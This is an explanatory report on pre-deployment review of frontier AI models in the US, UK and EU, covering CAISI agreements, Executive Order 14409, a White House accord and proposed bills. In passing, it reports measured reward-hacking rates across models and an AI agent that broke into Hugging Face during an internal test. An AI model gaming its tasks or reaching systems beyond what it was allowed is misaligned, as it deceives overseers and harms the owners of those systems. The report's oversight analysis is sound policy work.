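# Default settings and opt-out routes in pre-deployment review of frontier AI models

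## What pre-deployment review is and what its designer must decide

In pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release. The reviewer may be a government office or a private firm, and may or may not have the power to stop the release. Deployment means making a model available to the public, to selected partners or to the developer's own staff.

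This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. In late 2026, the few companies that build them include OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Some developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model run, so that anyone can download a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, which is one reason to review a model before release.

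Developers test their own models, often at length, but outsiders must take much of the result on trust. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessors work from public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A review regime sets rules for these matters in advance.

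### The reviewers

In the United States, the main civilian reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under President Biden as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, according to Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026). CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and three more developers joined in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced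 safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The benchmark for that decision is classified.

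Britain's reviewer is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the government's science department set up in November 2023. It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its access has also depended on the US government. The White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision, according to press reports cited in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Sanger describes the institute as far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, though its power comes from its staff and standing.

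The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. A duty to evaluate does not by itself oblige developers to let outsiders do the evaluation, and much of the detail is in the EU's Code of Practice.

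Private evaluators make up the rest of the field. Gray Swan (2026), an American AI security company, tests models privately for developers and also runs public evaluations, which it funds itself and keeps editorial control over. Its first public results show that one model's record is a poor guide to another's. Rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Demand for private reviewers is likely to grow, since six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

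People disagree about whether private firms can stand in for governments. Brundage and colleagues want a market of private auditors, partly so that oversight does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and agility. They also warn against auditors depending on the companies they audit, and call for disclosure of financial ties and other ways of paying auditors. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory review, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His objection is strongest for cyber and weapons risks, where the relevant knowledge is often secret, and much weaker for questions such as reward hacking.

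### Testing, reporting, advising and stopping

A news story that "the government reviewed the model" can mean any of four things, and they do not come as a package.

Testing measures what a model does, but even a stark result doesn't settle whether a company should release the model. UK AISI, for example, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on none, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, and a British cyber-security official cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

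Reporting is a separate step, and the audience varies. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint public report on a Moonshot model, and it includes scores on a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public could therefore know that a test had taken place without learning the results.

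A reviewer that advises goes further and tells the developer what to change or whether to delay release, but the developer can ignore the advice. NIST describes the results of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

Power to stop a release is the rarest of the four. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings, and the American executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagined regulators gaining this power in stages. Companies would first share the results of their own tests, then independent bodies would run the tests, and eventually a regulator would decide whether to authorise release based on the results.

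The body that tests a model need not have the power to stop it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which outside evaluators would report imminent dangers, but only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and only by going to a federal judge. Gottheimer's bill would combine the two roles by generally making release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. A government may also have the power to stop a model outside the review process. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and treats that step as distinct from the order's voluntary review.

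### Release to whom

A developer's staff, and then perhaps some chosen customers, may use a frontier model before the public does, and a regime can attach review to any of these steps. CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation before a model is publicly available. The executive order sets an earlier point. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If a rule applied only to public release, a developer could supply the model to a hundred selected companies without review.

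Internal use of models is harder for review to cover, and by late 2026 it had become difficult to ignore. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before public release, and that some may never be released. In July, an agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test involving an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that an operator offers to third parties. It would therefore not have covered the unreleased model in the incident that prompted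 it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should include internal use, because a model that never appears in an outside product can still cause harm. The drawback is that such a rule moves review into the middle of development, when staff constantly try out new versions. Reviewers cannot examine each one, so the designer of a regime that covers internal use has to specify which versions need review.

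### One model under three regimes

An invented example makes the terms for describing choices easier to follow. A company called Calder has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it to the public on 1 June.

In the first regime, review happens only on request. Nobody at Calder contacts the reviewer, so Heron is released on 1 June without outside review. The default, which is what happens to a model when its developer makes no choice, is release without review. Calder could have opted in, which means choosing to enter a review or route that would otherwise not apply.

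Under the second regime, a model is reviewed unless its developer opts out. If Calder again says nothing, Heron goes to the reviewer. To avoid that, Calder must do something, such as file a notice, and it may have to give reasons or give something up. An opt-out is a developer's choice to leave a review that would otherwise apply.

In the third regime there is no exit. Calder may object, and the reviewer examines Heron anyway.

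| What Calder does | Review only on request | Review unless the developer opts out | Review with no exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release without review | Review | Review |
| Asks for review | Review | Review | Review |
| Refuses review | Release without review | Release without review | Review, or no lawful release |

A company that is determined to have a review gets one under all three, and a company that is determined to avoid review can do so under the first two. The first two differ only in their results for the companies in the top row, which are undecided, short of time, or reluctant to refuse in writing.

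Any regime in the table can also include exemptions and lighter routes. An exemption puts a model or developer outside review without any choice by the developer. If the third regime covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Heron took less, Heron is exempt and Calder has nothing to decide. A model above the threshold is a covered model. Full review is the most demanding route a regime offers and includes outside testing of the model itself. A lighter route is a less demanding procedure that a developer may choose, or qualify for, instead. For instance, Calder might submit to a yearly audit of its safety procedures while nobody outside tests Heron. Calder would still be in a regime with no exit, but if the audit required very little, the practical difference from an opt-out would be small.

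Real schemes can mix these types. Under the American executive order, the NSA's label is compulsory and only the next step, handing over access, is opt-in, as the think-tank head Christopher Koopman points out in Breaking Defense (2026). A developer that declines the testing can therefore still carry the label.

### The decisions, in order

Someone who designs a regime has five things to settle.

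1. The default. Does review take place when a developer makes no choice, and if a developer may leave, what must it do to leave?

2. The deadline, and what follows if the reviewer misses it. The designer must fix how long the reviewer has and which event starts the clock. If time runs out, either the developer goes on waiting or it may release the model, which is clearance by lapse of time. Under the first rule a shortage of testers holds up a product indefinitely; under the second it lets an unexamined model through. Gottheimer's bill takes the second course.

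3. Coverage. A threshold can rest on computing power, on money or on measured capability. Capability is closest to what a regulator cares about, but Belfield observes that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it, and so governments have used computing power as a stand-in.

4. Lighter routes and their conditions. One candidate is a check by an independent verification organization, a private body that holds a government licence or registration to examine developers' models and safety practices. The reward may be a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a developer that follows a stated procedure. The designer has to say who qualifies and what would disqualify them later.

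5. How to check participation. A developer might show the reviewer an earlier version of the model, or allow too little access for the tests to mean much. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor leans heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest can it rule out serious deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Outsiders also need to know the terms of the review, and in September 2026 the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework that it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

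### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments at the White House | Sanger |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | Founding of UK AISI | Cavanaugh and Camilleri |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Schwab and colleagues |
| August 2024 | US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | MeriTalk |
| January 2025 | Rescission of Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
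| May 2026 | CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | White House |
| August 2026 | Completion of the US voluntary testing framework | CBS News |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Sanger |
| October 2026 | Reported end of the US block on British testing | Butcher |
| November 2026 | Introduction of Gottheimer's American AI Security Act | MeriTalk |
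| December 2026 | Meeting on carrying out the accord | Reuters |

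## Review by agreement: how the voluntary arrangements in the United States and Britain work

As of December 2026, neither the American nor the British government requires developers to submit frontier models for outside testing before release. In both countries the default is release without review, and developers can opt in to testing. The United States has three voluntary arrangements: CAISI's agreements with individual developers, a route through the national-security agencies under Executive Order 14409, and an accord in which companies promise to have their own safety controls checked. A company can take part in any one without the others.

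### The CAISI agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, it had by then renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, though that leaves out Meta.

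Under an agreement, the developer gives CAISI access to a model before the public can use it, often in a version with weakened safeguards or none. Tests on that version reveal little about how well the safeguards will hold after release, so testers who also want to assess this need a version with full safeguards as well.

Evaluators from other parts of government may join CAISI's staff in evaluating models, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters when a realistic test would use secret knowledge of weapons or of weaknesses in government networks. They cover joint research and assessment after release, when a developer may still be changing the model.

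The developer learns what government specialists found and can fix problems before release. It also gets a single point of contact, since Lutnick has made CAISI the federal government's main office for companies that want their commercial systems tested. The government learns more about what American models can do and how the country compares with foreign competitors.

CAISI cannot demand a model, delay its release or require fixes. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period and no penalty for a developer that ignores a finding or withdraws. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the proposals to establish it in law.

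No statute establishes the office, so an administration can easily reshape it, and it changed a good deal during 2026. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most accounts of its work use the old name. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes an office with no permanent director, a budget of $10 million a year and no recent public reports on the models it tests. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that the office's ties to the White House had also become closer, and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the office more money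 and attention.

These troubles affect how useful the agreements are, because a developer can keep every promise it made to CAISI and still get a superficial review if the office has too few people to do a thorough one.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a second route for examining models. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was the office already doing this kind of testing.

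The process starts with a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold score, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The NSA director applies the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

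Next, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The threshold is secret, so the developer has to ask to find out. A developer cannot decline the NSA's label, but the order gives the agency no means of examining an unreleased model the developer hasn't shared, so in practice labeling a model before release depends on the developer coming forward.

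The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The White House text makes this access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gives access for three days has also taken part. The developer chooses the release date from which the period is counted back, and the agencies have no right to extend it. The developer doesn't need their permission to release the model, so nothing happens if they fail to finish, and the end of the period doesn't count as clearance.

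An earlier draft had a window of 90 days. Trump called off its signing in May, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). That draft was also voluntary, and the main changes to it were a shorter window and an explicit clause ruling out a mandate. For a company that releases several major models a year, the difference between one month and three is considerable, even when it can legally opt out.

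The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to let defenders, such as the operators of power grids and banks, use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out that joint selection gives the government a say in which companies get a model early. Early access is commercially valuable, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that there are no established criteria for qualifying. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs.

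The clause at the end of section 3 that disclaims compulsory licensing and preclearance is narrower than some commentary suggests. It prevents officials from using section 3 as the basis for a mandate, but section 5 preserves any powers agencies hold under other laws. Section 5 also gives no one the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought an agency had mishandled its model would need some other legal ground, such as a contract.

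### The unpublished framework

The order left the working rules to a framework that agencies had to finish by 1 August. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions that included the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

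*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft of the framework. They had not seen the details of the finished version by the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief the industry. The framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish it, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

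There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret. If it were published, foreign governments would learn what American agencies know about cyberattacks, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument does not apply to the procedural rules, such as those on who may see a model, how the agencies protect it and what they tell the developer afterwards.

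Secrecy is a particular problem for an opt-in scheme because companies have to know what they are joining. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefings could face a complicated choice about whether to join. The large developers can ask officials directly, but a smaller one would have to weigh the burden of taking part against benefits it can't read about.

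According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

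### Britain: access by consent

Because UK AISI has no statutory powers, it can't choose which version of a model it receives or delay a release to finish its tests. Each developer decides whether to give access, and on what terms.

UK AISI has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, by the Associated Press's comparison, and it can offer developers confirmation from an outside expert. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and supplied it instead to selected organisations. Some observers dismissed this as publicity. The institute then found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) treats this finding as independent support for Anthropic's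 claims. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and the institute could not have ordered it to do so.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the institute can test the model without anyone's agreement, but by then the release has already happened.

### What stands behind a voluntary request

In June 2026, the same month as the executive order, the Trump administration used an export-control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The directive did not rely on the executive order's review framework, which the agencies had not yet finished. It is the clearest sign that a government may be able to suspend access to a model even if it cannot require testing.

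Such a power does not replace review, because officials can use it against one model without examining any others, and developers cannot tell in advance which capabilities will trigger it. It does change what a developer has to weigh before declining a test. Early contact with the government might reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix, and might persuade officials that a suspension is unnecessary. But the order contains no safe harbour, so the government could still restrict a model after its developer has given the NSA its full 30 days, and could even do so because of the test results. Given these possibilities, a cautious company might decide to cooperate, or to hand over as little as possible.

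The government has pressured developers in other ways too. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still under way in May. The dispute shows how much a developer can have at stake in its relations with Washington, and that courts may limit how officials use their leverage. It did not concern pre-deployment review, so it is not evidence that the government punishes companies for declining tests.

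The prospect of compulsory review also puts pressure on developers. CAISI announced its May agreements one day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory system. The reports probably did not produce the agreements, since the companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, but developers had reason to show that voluntary testing worked. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the executive order's scheme as voluntary in form but creating a lasting framework, including the classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. A later Congress could build on that framework if it wanted to make review mandatory.

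### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not a signatory.

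Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to prevent them from gaining unauthorized access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that any faults get fixed. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the external assessor, and oversees the fixes.

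On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. According to a White House statement quoted by Reuters, the companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The accord does not prescribe a common method of testing, so two auditors could look at very different things and both report no problems.

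An audit of this kind checks whether a company's monitoring and safeguards work as intended, whereas a pre-release test examines what a particular model can do. Suppose that Calder, the invented company from the earlier example, signed the accord and its auditor found the controls in good order in January. Calder could then release Heron in June without anyone outside the company having tested it, and still comply with the accord. The auditor might choose to test models, but the accord does not make a model's release depend on such testing.

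The accord does cover some cases that CAISI's pre-release tests can miss. Its controls apply during training, so they could catch a dangerous model that the company uses internally and never sells. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The model | The model's cyber capabilities | The company's controls |
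| Who examines it | CAISI and other federal experts | Federal agencies, with the NSA director deciding on coverage | An auditor that the company hires |
| When | Before public release, and sometimes after | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During training and deployment, with no test tied to release |
| If the company never joins | No test | No test before release | No audit |

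Enforcement is the accord's weakest point. The Associated Press reports that the government does not appoint the auditors and by November had not explained how it would monitor the companies' progress. It also reports that developers can limit what outside evaluation firms see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to set up internal evaluations or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government tester can use classified knowledge and does not depend on the developer for fees, but this is persuasive only if the government office has the staff and independence to do the work.

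### The case for voluntary review

Ball and Frazier wrote in May, before the order, when the White House was reportedly considering a compulsory system. They objected mainly that the president probably had no legal authority to create one. The most likely basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. President Biden had relied on it for the AI testing requirements in his 2023 order.

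Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III provides for loans, grants and other incentives to produce critical goods. Title VII lets officials gather information from companies, which comes closest to what a review system needs. But Ball and Frazier argue that this power exists to find weak points in the country's industrial base, through testimony and the inspection of books, records and premises, not to make companies hand over models for testing. They also dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act because they think courts would not let a president stretch either law to cover such testing.

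They call their analysis preliminary, and it does not discuss export controls, which the administration used against Fable 5 a month later. Still, suspending access to one model is a much narrower step than requiring every developer to submit to tests. The larger limitation is that their argument covers only what a president can do alone. Congress could authorize mandatory testing by statute, and some members have proposed doing so.

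Ball and Frazier argue that the government can get much of what it wants with the tools it has. Developers would let CAISI test a model with important new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat to critical systems, it would tell CISA, whose director would decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and private companies find and repair their weaknesses.

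On this view, review can be useful without a veto, because the aim is to give defenders time. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a highly capable hacking model would probably meet the test for emergency help. That legal claim looks doubtful, because a lawyer could reply that a general rise in danger is not a "specific" incident. Two or three weeks is also very little time for a small hospital to repair its systems, even with federal money.

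They expect developers to agree out of self-interest, because no company wants headlines about a wave of cyberattacks after it has bypassed federal testing, and a short, fixed test is preferable to a compulsory regime. Their condition is that CISA must handle shared information as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws from private researchers, since companies would otherwise conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

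The administration's argument is mainly about speed. In the order's opening section, it credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation, and promises rapid deployment of the best and most secure technology. Delay does harm, particularly when a new model would help defenders as well as attackers, but this is a reason to keep review short more than a reason to make it optional. A compulsory review with a firm 30-day limit need not take longer than a voluntary review that uses all 30 days. Compulsion would, however, add legal disputes, paperwork and the risk that officials later lengthen the window.

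### The unwilling developer

The main objection is that a voluntary system can't bind the developers that most need oversight. An article in Just Security gives three examples: a reckless company, one controlled by a foreign adversary, and one that cooperates today but later changes its mind. The article approves of much of the order. It argues that cyber capability is a good basis for a legal threshold because the test is relatively objective, since a model either exploits an existing software flaw or does not. The author says that, with a benchmark available, the remaining obstacle to a mandate is political.

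This somewhat understates the difficulty. Testers can observe whether a model exploits a given flaw, but someone must still decide how many successes, on how difficult a set of targets, make a model dangerous enough to be covered. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that checking an agent's final result can hide serious mistakes made along the way. Just Security itself accepts that benchmarks for harms such as bioweapons are more contested. These difficulties affect voluntary testing too, but they matter more when a company's right to release a model depends on the result.

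Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that the five developers with CAISI agreements build many of the most capable American models, so compulsion would add little for now. That is a fair description of 2026, but it does not address the worry that a company might change its mind. Defenders can also point out that an American mandate would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes its weights abroad. This is true, but it weakens only one of Just Security's three cases, since the other two concern companies that American law could reach.

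The remaining argument is that concern for their reputation will keep developers in the scheme. Ball and Frazier proposed publicly disclosed, objective evaluations, but the government chose classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework, with no duty to disclose who took part. A company that skips the review may therefore avoid the bad press that is supposed to deter it, because reporters may not find out. Publishing a list of reviewed models, but not their results, would restore some of that pressure while keeping review voluntary.

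## Making review compulsory: who decides, how long it takes and what happens when time runs out

Members of Congress and two leading developers have proposed replacing voluntary testing with legal duties, but none of their federal proposals had become law by December 2026. From January, Democrats will control both houses of Congress while a Republican remains president. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both parties are interested in the subject, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

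Proposals for mandatory review differ mainly in who reviews the model, whether release must wait, who can stop the release, and what happens if the reviewer is late. One bill would require a company to wait while an intelligence agency tested its model. Another would require the company to hire a private verifier, but would not require anyone outside the company to decide whether a given model should be released.

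### Waiting for a government test

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Each time, they would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would examine the models, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department.

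The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so the bill would both broaden review and make it compulsory.

Each review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. After that, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it had carried out the NSA's recommendations, which would therefore work much like licence conditions. If the NSA had not finished in time, the developer could release the model anyway, just as it could after a review that produced no recommendations.

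OpenAI proposed a weaker duty in "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a blueprint for a federal law that it published on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the executive order. Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reproduces the blueprint under the same title and criticises it provision by provision.

Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, money and staff. Once the office had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else it needed, the developer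 could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's plan puts pressure on companies mainly by requiring them to publish warnings. Under the executive order, a company can ignore a federal warning without the public ever hearing of it. OpenAI's plan would make the company disclose the warning, and a court might later examine why it went ahead. Khan compares the plan to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. Khan thinks this is workable for most of what the plan covers but not for catastrophes, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo a biological attack.

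Anthropic made a stronger proposal eight days after OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", alongside the company's Advanced AI Framework. Khan describes the proposal as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened.

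In aviation, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified the design, even if certification takes an extra year. Taken literally, the comparison would rule out automatic clearance of an AI model when the review deadline passes, because a late review would delay the release.

### Emergency powers without a release decision

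The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, would require each of the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization. The verifier would continually assess whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations were adequate, and could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

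The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines what counts as adequate. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is an unusual standard for an auditor. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

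A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This deadline runs from the finding and doesn't limit how long the verifier may spend testing. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, which leaves the secretary a lot of room for judgment.

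The power over internal use matters because it would let the government act against a model that only the developer's staff could use. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover such models, but it would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order under the act could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

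In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act for never requiring a verifier or the government to decide before public release whether to block a model. The developer would make that decision itself. Under the bill, it must publish a framework that includes information on how it reviews its own risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally.

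Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version, but she had not published its text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The new version would broaden the duty to report incidents and let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Developers would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to build further models largely without people) and undergo audits of it. The reported changes do not include a decision on whether to release a model.

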